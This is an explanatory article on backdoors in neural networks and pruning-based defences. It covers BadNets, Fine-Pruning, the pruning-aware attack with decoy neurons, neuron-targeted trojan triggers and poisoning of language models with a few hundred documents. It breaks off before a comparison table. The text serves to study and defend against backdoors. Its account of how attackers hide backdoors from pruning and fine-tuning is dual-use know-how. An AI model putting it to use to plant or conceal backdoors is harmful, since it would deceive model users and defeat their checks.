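# Pruning defences against neural-network backdoors, and attacks that choose neurons by rank

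## Backdoors, neurons and what pruning removes

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of sunglasses, a noise in a recording or a phrase in a text. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually by setting them to zero. Engineers first used it to make networks smaller and faster, and since 2018 security researchers have also used it against backdoors. If a handful of neurons produce the hidden behaviour, deleting them removes the backdoor while keeping the rest of the network.

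The user does not know which neurons those are, so a pruning method has to rank the neurons by some score and delete them in that order. An attacker who can predict the ranking can try to place the backdoor in neurons that the method will keep. Much of the research since 2018 has alternated between new rankings and attacks designed to evade them.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some examples and label those examples with the answer they want. A network that fits all its training examples has to fit the poisoned ones too. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with a network that sorts pictures of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network classified 90.3%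 of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoored network can be pictured as two networks, one that does the intended task and one that detects the trigger, with a switch between them. An attacker can't just add the second network, because the user usually specifies the architecture (the number of layers and the size of each). Training therefore has to fit both functions into the same neurons, which it does easily. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label, and the error on clean images never rose by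 more than 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tests the model on clean images will not notice the backdoor.

The attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. In the digit experiments, poisoning 10% of the training images was enough, but for large language models the share can be far smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents made all of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the result does not show that 250 documents would implant a more elaborate one. However, smaller experiments with other behaviours also suggested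 that success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

An attacker with access to a network's weights, the numbers set by training, can also change them directly without tampering with the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as model poisoning, and warns of the same danger in supply chains, where a user takes a model or component from someone else. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attackers who edit a published checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) and others who flip individual bits in the memory of the machine running it. Inspecting the training data does not help against these attacks. When the user has only the model to work on, NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean it.

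### The supplier and the user

Most work on pruning assumes two parties, a user and a supplier who may be malicious. Later researchers mostly start from the version of this setup in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). The user wants a network but lacks the means to train one, and hands the job to the supplier; in a common variant, the user downloads a finished model instead. A malicious supplier controls the training data and procedure and may even set weights by hand, but has to deliver the architecture the user ordered and reach satisfactory accuracy on test examples the supplier has never seen.

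The user has the weights, and can run the model and inspect its internal workings. The user also has some clean data, held back to check the supplier's work, but does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Training a replacement is not a practical option, because the user went to a supplier to avoid that expense.

An honest supplier may also have trained the model on data that someone else poisoned. The user's position is then much the same, but an attacker who can only plant documents on the web has far less control over which neurons end up carrying the backdoor than one who can edit the weights. Several of the attacks on pruning depend on that control.

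Two measurements run through the whole literature. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor meant to produce one particular label, Abbasi and colleagues write them as

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}],$$

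where $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean input with correct label $y$, and $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added. Definitions shift a little with the attack. When the attacker wants any wrong answer at all, Liu and colleagues count the proportional fall in accuracy that the trigger causes. For a language model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, Souly and colleagues count as clean accuracy the share of untriggered outputs that stay in the original language.

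A defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, because measuring that requires the trigger. Researchers report both numbers because they planted the backdoor themselves. Real defenders therefore have to decide when to stop pruning without the published curves that show the success rate dropping to zero after so many deletions.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

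$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. Because of the ReLU, many activations are exactly zero. A neuron is dormant if its activation is at or near zero on clean inputs.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a map with one activation for each position. In the pruning literature, a filter and its map (its output channel) count as a single neuron, so "pruning a neuron" in a convolutional layer means deleting one channel. The neuron's mean activation is an average over positions as well as images.

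Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs match the labels. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually in smaller steps and, in this setting, on clean data. It is much faster than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

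Pruning became an obvious defence because of what Gu and colleagues found in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger did not change the activations of the other neurons. A backdoor neuron is one whose removal lowers the attack success rate, and here the backdoor neurons seemed to be separate from the useful ones and so easy to prune. This was an observation about particular networks, though, and a backdoor does not need to have neurons of its own.

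### Why a network can lose many neurons

Deleting neurons is a workable defence only if the network can do without them. Engineers trying to make networks smaller had already found that many neurons matter little. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, ran 50,000 pictures through VGG-16, a large image-recognition network, and counted how often each neuron output zero. They found 631 neurons that did so more than 90% of the time. A zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so these neurons can contribute little to the final answer. Hu and colleagues deleted neurons from two layers in six rounds, retraining after each. The final network had about 39% of the original parameters, and the right class was among its top five predictions for 89.8% of pictures, up from 88.4%.

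Pruning too much at once damages the network. Pruning four groups of layers together reduced the same figure to 46.7%, and only retraining raised it again. This matters because a defender may not have the data or computing power to retrain at length.

Networks have spare capacity because designers pick layer sizes by habit and err on the large side, and perhaps because oversized networks are easier to train. The amount varies with the task. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed up to 98% of the connections in small networks that read handwritten characters, with minimal loss. Accuracy stayed nearly level for most of the pruning and then collapsed. However, they removed individual connections and retrained after each of 5,000 steps, so the 98% figure doesn't show how many whole neurons a defender could delete at once from a larger network.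 The shape of the accuracy curve is more useful here, since a long plateau lets a defender prune a lot before accuracy falls.

A network's spare capacity also gives an attacker room to add a backdoor. Liu and colleagues infer this capacity from the success of backdoor attacks, in which the victim networks learned the hidden behaviour without getting noticeably worse at their proper task.

A defender who prunes in steps therefore monitors clean accuracy and stops when it has fallen by a fixed amount, called the accuracy budget. Liu and colleagues used 4 percentage points. Defenders rely on this budget because they cannot measure the attack success rate, but it only limits the loss of clean accuracy and does not show whether the backdoor is gone.

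### Ranking by weight and ranking by activation

There are two simple ways to decide which neurons to delete first. Pruning by weight size looks only at the model. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, add up the absolute values of all the weights in a filter, sort the filters of a layer by this weight sum, and delete those with the smallest. Small weights tend to produce weak activations, which is why the rule works at all, and it needs no data. On a version of VGG-16 for small photographs they removed 64% of the parameters, and after retraining the error was 6.60%, against 6.75% before. Deleting the smallest filters also did less harm than deleting the same number at random or deleting the largest. (In other writing "weight pruning" often means deleting single weights. Here the weights only supply the score, and whole neurons go.)

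Pruning by activation needs data because it scores each neuron by its activations on real inputs. Hu and colleagues counted how often each neuron's activation was zero. The 2018 pruning defence of Liu and colleagues calculates each neuron's mean activation on clean inputs and deletes the neurons with the lowest means first.

Ranking neurons by weight and ranking them by activation often give similar results, but they differ in the case that matters most for backdoors. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, note that large weights also contribute little to the output if the inputs never activate them. Pruning by activation deletes a neuron with such weights, while pruning by weight keeps it.

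Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, score each filter by using the network's gradients to estimate how much the training error would change if the filter were removed. This worked better than weight size or activation for pruning networks that classify species of birds and flowers. But like Li and Hu, they wanted to save computation while keeping accuracy. A defender needs to remove backdoor neurons before useful ones, and a score that is excellent for compression can still rank them in the wrong order.

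### An illustration with six neurons

The following layer is invented, and so are its numbers. Neuron E carries the backdoor.

| Neuron | Mean clean activation | Mean triggered activation | Weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 9 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| E | 0.1 | 7.0 | 8 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

E is easy to identify as the backdoor neuron from all three columns, because it is the only neuron that the trigger changes much. The user does not have the middle column, and in the other two E looks like a neuron with large weights that does almost nothing.

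A neuron can have large weights and still be inactive until the trigger appears, because its bias can cancel the input from clean pictures. Suppose neuron E has two incoming weights, 5 and 3, and a bias of −7. On a typical clean picture its inputs are 1 and 0, so the total is 5 − 7 = −2 and the ReLU returns zero. If the trigger raises the second input to 3, the total becomes 5 + 9 − 7 = 7 and the neuron activates.

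Suppose the user starts from a clean accuracy of 95% and prunes by clean activation, lowest first, so the order is F, E, D, C, B. Deleting F leaves accuracy at 95%, and so does deleting E, which contributed almost nothing on clean pictures. Deleting D lowers accuracy to 92%, C to 80% and B to 45%. The user will accept a loss of at most 4 points, to 91%, and so deletes F, E and D but keeps C. Deleting E already removed the backdoor, but the user has no way of knowing this and loses another 3 points by deleting D, which was harmless.

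Pruning by weight sum gives the order F, D, C, A, E, B, which puts the useful neurons C and A before E. If E again makes no difference on clean pictures, accuracy is 95% after F, 92% after D and 80% after C, so under the same budget the user has to stop after two deletions, with the backdoor intact. Deleting C and A to reach E would leave the network too inaccurate to be of much use.

The result depends on when pruning stops as well as on how the neurons are ranked. A user who prunes by activation but decides in advance to delete only one neuron in six removes F and leaves E. A user who prunes only as far as accuracy is unaffected also removes E. Allowing a loss of up to 15 points would remove C as well, without making the network any safer.

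So far, we have assumed that E has low activation on clean pictures. If the attacker had instead made E average 2.0 on clean pictures, between C and B, the activation ranking would be F, D, C, E, B, A. The user willing to lose 4 points would then stop at C and keep the backdoor.

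## Pruning dormant neurons and the first attack built to survive it, 2017–2018

The pruning defence of 2018 grew out of Gu and colleagues' discovery of three groups of trigger neurons in one of their traffic-sign networks. To find these groups, they averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean pictures and over pictures with the trigger, then plotted the difference between the two averages.

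This network had an untargeted backdoor, meaning the attacker wanted a yellow square on any sign to produce a wrong answer, no matter which. The network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square.

The trigger neurons were in a late layer, which affects where a defender should look. In the handwritten-digit networks, some first-layer filters had specialised in the trigger, but Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks. They think this is partly because road signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, whereas the bright pixels on the digits were always in the same corner. The network probably needs several layers to detect the sticker.

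Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to showing that these neurons caused the misclassification and did not merely respond to the trigger. They considered a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish traffic signs, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the fully connected ones. The same neurons still responded to the trigger in the adapted network. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network adapted from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The researchers then multiplied the incoming weights of the trigger neurons in the backdoored US network by a constant and adapted it again. Accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones with a factor of 20, and 59.4% and 30.8% with a factor of 100.

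Changing those few neurons made the trigger far more damaging, so they evidently carried at least part of the backdoor. Clean accuracy also fell, which means the trigger neurons were not completely separate from the network's normal function, at least once their weights had grown.

Users may not notice if someone tampers with a model while they are downloading it. Gu and colleagues found 22 model pages without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file, in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. They suggested better security for such collections, and also looking for parts of a network that clean test inputs never activate and inspecting what those parts do. A year later, two of the three researchers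 helped turn this second suggestion into a defence that deletes the inactive parts without trying to interpret them.

### Deleting the dormant neurons

There was little to compare a new defence with in 2018. Some researchers had tried retraining on a limited amount of clean data and concluded that it did not work, and others had tested their ideas only on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues proposed a method that needs nothing beyond the model and a set of clean inputs:

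1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the mean activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest mean.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Go on deleting neurons in increasing order of mean activation until the accuracy budget is used up.

In symbols, the ranking score of neuron $j$ is

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i),$$

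where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the clean inputs and $a_j(x_i)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x_i$.

The method requires little extra work, because the defender only has to run the network on clean inputs, which any careful user would do anyway to check its accuracy. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that neurons in later layers represent more specific features, so deleting one has a larger effect on the output.

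Pruning went through three phases in their experiments. At first it had no effect, because the lowest-ranked neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Next it removed neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held steady. Finally it removed neurons needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy dropped until the defender had to stop.

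The defender sees only the last of these changes, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops. By then they will have deleted all the dormant neurons, so the exact order of deletion among them hardly matters. If the backdoor depends on those neurons, deleting them also removes the backdoor.

### Tests on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tried the method on three backdoors that other researchers had already published, each on a different kind of task.

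The face-recognition network had to identify 1,283 people, using 100 pictures of each. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which the researchers superimposed on the faces of 180 people, labelling all those pictures as one target person. The network identified 97.8% of clean faces correctly and classified every face with the sunglasses as the target person.

The speech network recognised spoken digits, and its trigger was a noise pattern added to the recording. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify each triggered digit as the next one, such as a "three" as a "four". The researchers added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. Clean accuracy was 99%, but the backdoor worked on only 77% of triggered recordings, so it was weaker from the start than the other two backdoors.

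For traffic signs they reproduced the untargeted attack of Gu and colleagues, adding to the training data a triggered copy of every picture with a randomly chosen wrong label. Clean accuracy was 85%. The attack success rate, here the proportional fall in accuracy that the trigger causes, was 99.2%. As a formula, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

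where $A_{\text{triggered}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the network's accuracy with and without the trigger.

In all three networks, the success rate stayed high until the researchers had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, then fell steeply. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, whose last convolutional layer has 256 neurons, that is roughly 174 to 210 neurons. Pruning only half of the layer would have left all three backdoors working. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level when the success rate fell.

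Since a real defender cannot see the steep fall, the more useful results are those under the accuracy budget of 4 percentage points. Attack success then went from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The starting figures differ by about a point from those given with the attacks themselves.)

Liu and colleagues describe the pruned networks as immune to the backdoors, which is fair for faces but too strong for speech and traffic signs. About one in eight recordings with the trigger still produced the attacker's digit. The 35% for traffic signs is harder to judge, because a sticker can also confuse a network without a backdoor. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, a yellow square lowered such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which is an attack success rate of about 9% by the formula above. Some of the 35% may come from the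 sticker covering the sign, but probably not most of it.

### An attack that expects pruning

The defence assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs leave dormant. This was true of networks backdoored by ordinary poisoning, but nobody had yet tried to build one that violated the assumption. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could make a network use the same neurons for its proper task and for recognising the trigger. They called the result the pruning-aware attack. It is an early example of an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it will face.

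The attacker prunes the network before the defender does. The attacker first trains a network on clean data, removes the neurons that stay dormant, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. Because this network has few neurons to spare, the backdoor has to use neurons that clean inputs also activate. If the smaller network can't learn both the original task and the backdoor well enough, the attacker restores a neuron and trains again.

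The attacker can't deliver this smaller network, because the user has specified how many neurons each layer should have. So the attacker puts the dormant neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that clean inputs still do not activate them. A defender who ranks neurons by mean activation will delete the decoys first and find, as expected, that clean accuracy does not change. After that, the defender can only prune neurons that the network uses for clean inputs, and the backdoor is in those same neurons.

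The decoys also look normal on inspection, because they have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, where they would be dormant too.

The activations showed that the attack had worked as planned. In the face network, clean and triggered pictures activated the same neurons in the last convolutional layer, and the other 84% or so were dormant for both. Only about 3% of the neurons were active in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256) and about 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256).

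Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a neuron could respond to ordinary faces and still signal the presence of sunglasses. The trigger could suppress neurons that are normally active, so that their inactivity becomes the signal. Or it could activate a neuron more strongly than clean inputs do, since the ReLU function has no upper limit. For example, a neuron that averages 2 on clean pictures could reach 20 when the trigger is present. It would still rank as useful, like neuron E in the six-neuron example after the attacker had raised its clean activation.

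On undefended networks, the attack worked nearly as well as the ordinary attack. On faces and speech, clean accuracy and attack success were within about half a percentage point of the ordinary attack's, or slightly better for the attacker. On traffic signs, attack success was 90% instead of 99%, and clean accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.9%.

Pruning now failed on all three tasks:

- **Faces.** Clean accuracy fell first, while the sunglasses went on working. The backdoor did fail eventually, but clean accuracy was below 23% by then, so there was no usable network left to protect.
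- **Speech.** Clean accuracy and attack success declined together. Getting attack success down to the 13% that pruning had reached before now meant a 55% loss of clean accuracy, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.
- **Traffic signs.** Clean accuracy fell and attack success stayed high.

This attack requires a supplier who controls training and can edit the network. The experiments show that the backdoor and the useful behaviour can share neurons, but not how often this happens when nobody arranges it.

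### Why fine-tuning can miss a dormant neuron

A user with somewhat more computing power can also fine-tune the network on clean data, which Liu and colleagues tested as a defence on its own. The network can still respond to the trigger afterwards, because training changes only the weights that affect the training error, and a dormant backdoor neuron has no effect on the error for clean inputs.

The reason is visible in the formulas for training. Networks learn by gradient descent, which means calculating how the error $L$ would change with a small change in each weight, and moving the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Let $z$ be the total that a neuron passes to the ReLU, so that its activation is $a = \max(0, z)$. The gradient for an incoming weight $w_i$, which multiplies the input $x_i$, is

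$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ equals 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If the total is negative, the gradient is zero and the weight stays as it is. The same goes for the bias. The weight that carries the neuron's output to the next layer does not change either, because its gradient is proportional to $a$, which is also zero.

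Neuron E in the six-neuron example had a total of −2 on a typical clean picture. If the total is negative on every clean picture, fine-tuning on those pictures will not change the neuron's weights, however long the defender continues. The neuron will still activate when the trigger raises the total above zero.

Fine-tuning left two of the three ordinary backdoors at least partly intact. Attack success fell only from 99.1% to 92.1% on traffic signs, and from 77.0% to 43.5% on speech. On faces, however, it fell from 100% to 0%, even though the backdoor neurons in that network had looked as distinct from the useful ones as those in the other two. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The neurons may have had a low average activation but still responded to some clean faces, which would have produced a gradient. Fine-tuning may also have changed the layers before or after them enough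 to break the connection. Strictly, the argument applies only to a neuron that no clean input activates, and only to the weights directly attached to it.

### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues combined pruning and fine-tuning in a defence they called fine-pruning. The defender prunes the dormant neurons, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning removes the neurons behind an ordinary backdoor, which fine-tuning alone would leave unchanged, and fine-tuning then restores the clean accuracy lost to pruning. Pruning removes only decoy neurons when the attack is pruning-aware, but that attack's backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs activate. These neurons receive gradients during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can change them.

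The following table gives the results of Liu and colleagues as clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
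| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. It almost eliminated the two targeted backdoors under both attacks. The untargeted backdoor partly survived, with success rates of 28.8% and 36.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack is easier because any mistake counts as a success.

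Besides repairing the pruned networks, fine-tuning further weakened their backdoors. Pruning alone reduced the ordinary speech backdoor's success rate to 13%, and fine-tuning then reduced it to 2%. For traffic signs, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 35% to 28.8%.

Fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network, so that result is little evidence that adding pruning helps. The evidence for combining the two comes from the other two networks. It is strongest for the ordinary attack on traffic signs, where fine-tuning left attack success at 92.1% and fine-pruning reduced it to 28.8%.

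The speech results do not quite fit the explanation. If the pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor into active neurons, fine-tuning alone should work well against it. But the attack still succeeded 52.0% of the time after fine-tuning, more often than the ordinary attack did. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate to 0%, although the explanation implies that the pruning step removed only decoys and should have made no difference. Perhaps the pruning went past the decoys and also removed some of the shared neurons. A defender who prunes until accuracy falls would naturally do this, and in this network clean accuracy and attack success did decline together. If so, pruning contributed more against the pruning-aware attack than Liu and colleagues credit it with.

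### The attacker's dilemma

A backdoor in dormant neurons resists fine-tuning, but a defender who prunes the least active neurons will remove it. If the attacker puts it in active neurons instead, the defender cannot prune them without ruining the network, but fine-tuning changes their weights. Using both defences therefore removes the backdoor in either case, provided that the fine-tuning changes active neurons enough to destroy it.

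Liu and colleagues treat this as a game. They define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, so a perfect network without a backdoor scores 1, and the attacker wants the number to be as low as possible. For speech recognition the values are:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

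The 0.555, for example, is the clean accuracy of 0.990 after fine-tuning minus the attack success rate of 0.435. Fine-pruning gives the defender a higher score in both columns, so the defender can choose it without knowing which attack to expect. The attacker then does best with the ordinary attack, which limits the defender's score to 0.968.

Liu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning alone would not be enough, even though it seems to cope with the pruning-aware attack, because an attacker who expected it would go back to the ordinary attack and hide the backdoor in dormant neurons. The traffic-sign figures support this. By the same calculation, a defender who only fine-tunes gets −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one, compared with 0.585 and 0.508 with fine-pruning. In the speech matrix, though, an attacker facing fine-tuning does better with the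 pruning-aware attack, which leaves the defender with 0.468 rather than 0.555. Fine-pruning is still the better defence there, but not for the reason the researchers give.

For face recognition, fine-tuning and fine-pruning work almost equally well. Both score 0.978 against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning scores 0.001 higher against the pruning-aware attack.

The matrix also gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. A company that uses face recognition to unlock doors would probably give up several points of accuracy to stop strangers in sunglasses from getting in. More importantly, the game includes only two attacks, neither designed to survive pruning and fine-tuning together, and an attacker could look for one that is.

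### What the 2018 experiments left open

Liu and colleagues tested three convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they could not say whether the defence would work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. The networks were also small by later standards, and fine-tuning converged within minutes on powerful graphics processors. The researchers noted that fine-pruning makes sense only while it takes much less computation than training a replacement.

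Fine-pruning's success may also depend on the attacker's training settings. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained the sunglasses backdoor again with different settings, such as the learning rate, and obtained a network in which clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-pruning left its attack success rate at 95.97%. The pruning-aware attack had needed a deliberate procedure to make clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons, but here changing the training settings was enough. Later tests found similar failures in newer kinds of network, including the image-recognition transformer in *DF-LoGiT* (2026).

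The limit that Liu and colleagues discuss at most length concerns the fine-tuning step. Fine-tuning continues training from the attacker's weights, changing them in small steps to lower the error on clean data, until it reaches a local minimum, where no small change lowers the error further. If the attacker can supply weights close to a local minimum where the network still has the backdoor, fine-tuning will settle there and the backdoor will survive. The researchers had no proof that an attacker could not do this.

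They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, to move the network away from the attacker's starting point. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, because it would erase everything the network had learned and leave the defender training from scratch. They left open how much noise would remove the backdoor without destroying the rest.

Later measurements suggest that unfavourable starting points are common and that attackers do not need to search for them. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoored classifier of small photographs. The trigger was a second image blended into the whole picture. They fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and most of the weights in the last convolutional layer hardly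 changed.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements also qualify the explanation from 2018. They calculated the gradients for all 512 neurons in that layer at the start of fine-tuning and sorted the neurons by how strongly the trigger affected them. The gradients were all very small, and those of the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor were not noticeably smaller than the others. They attribute this to the network's good fit to the clean data. A network that already classifies nearly all its clean examples correctly has little error left, so fine-tuning barely changes any of its neurons, dormant or active. This weakens one side of the attacker's dilemma, because fine-tuning threatens a backdoor in active neurons only if it changes those neurons substantially.

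The small amount of clean data might seem to be the problem, but Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, found much the same when they fine-tuned with all the clean data they had. They tested four attacks and followed the straight line from the original weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and beyond:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2.$$

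At $t = 1$, where fine-tuning ends, the error on clean pictures had fallen, but every attack except the simple BadNets trigger still worked. Fine-tuning does not always remove BadNets backdoors either, since a BadNets attack on traffic signs withstood it best in the 2018 tests. Further along the same line, between $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, attack success dropped sharply with little loss of clean accuracy.

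Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that the attacker's training leaves the network at a local minimum of the error on triggered inputs, while also fitting clean inputs well. Near such a minimum, the error on triggered inputs grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so a small move barely affects the backdoor. In these networks, weights without a working backdoor were nearby, but fine-tuning stopped before reaching them because the error on clean data was already low.

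## Why attackers choose neurons with large weights, 2018–2021

In the pruning-aware attack, training determines which active neurons will carry the backdoor. An attacker can also pick a neuron first and design the trigger around it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) published such an attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, three months before *Fine-Pruning*, whose first author is a different Liu. They picked the neuron with the largest incoming weights. Their reason was not to evade pruning, although a defender who ranks neurons by weight would delete that neuron last.

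### Designing a trigger for a chosen neuron

The attacker here takes a trained network that someone else has published, alters it and republishes it. Unlike the malicious supplier in *Fine-Pruning*, this attacker has none of the original training data, which makes it hard to add a backdoor without damaging the network.

Two simpler attempts failed. In one, the researchers took a face-recognition network and continued its training on public photographs with an arbitrary trigger. The backdoor then worked on 99% of the new photographs but on only 36% of photographs of people the network already knew. The extra training had changed the weights too little to override what the network had learned about those faces. In the other, they looked for the neurons that reacted most to an arbitrary trigger and enlarged the weights leading from them to the output. Accuracy was about 65% on ordinary pictures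 and 64% on triggered ones. Many neurons reacted slightly to the trigger, and usually none reacted strongly.

They therefore reversed the order and let the network determine the trigger:

1. The attacker decides on the trigger's shape and position, such as a small logo in a corner, and on one internal neuron. A search then finds the pixel values inside that shape that make the neuron's activation as high as possible.
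2. To replace the missing training data, the attacker generates artificial pictures that the network confidently assigns to each of its classes.
3. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron, using these pictures with and without the trigger. Retraining strengthens the link from the neuron to the target class and weakens other links to that class, so that clean pictures still get the right label.

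Liu, Ma and colleagues tested this attack on four networks that recognise faces, spoken digits, people's ages and the sentiment of sentences. The attack success rate was between 88.6% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. A fifth network steered a car in a simulator, where a billboard with the trigger made the car drift off the road.

### Why the weights had to be large

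The selection rule is

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \sum_i |w_{ij}|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in the preceding layer to neuron $j$. This is the same weight sum that Li and colleagues used for pruning, and in the six-neuron example it picks neuron B.

The rule came about because, for some neurons, the search found no pixel values that produced a high activation, even after a very large number of steps. Liu, Ma and colleagues noticed that these neurons had unusually small weights connecting them to the layers before and after. They suggest that such neurons may detect special features that have little to do with the part of the picture the trigger covers.

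Some simple arithmetic shows why small weights are an obstacle. Suppose the trigger can change each of a neuron's inputs by at most $\delta$. The total $z$ that the neuron passes to the ReLU can then change by at most

$$|\Delta z| = \Big|\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i\Big| \le \delta \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If no input can change by more than 3, a neuron with a weight sum of 1 can change by at most 3, and one with a weight sum of 9 by at most 27. A large weight sum doesn't guarantee a large change, because the trigger may be unable to change the inputs that matter, or to change them in the right direction. The rule also considers only one layer of connections, but Liu, Ma and colleagues found this good enough in practice.

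This reasoning does not involve pruning. They tested two defences, blurring the input and reducing its range of colours. They also suggested checking whether a network's mistakes cluster on one class, since a backdoor produces many wrong answers with the same label.

### How much the choice of neuron mattered

Liu, Ma and colleagues compared several choices on the face network, which had a clean accuracy of about 78% before the attack. They measured attack success separately for people who were in the network's training data and people who were not. The trigger settings differ between the three comparisons, so rows are comparable only within the same comparison. All figures are percentages.

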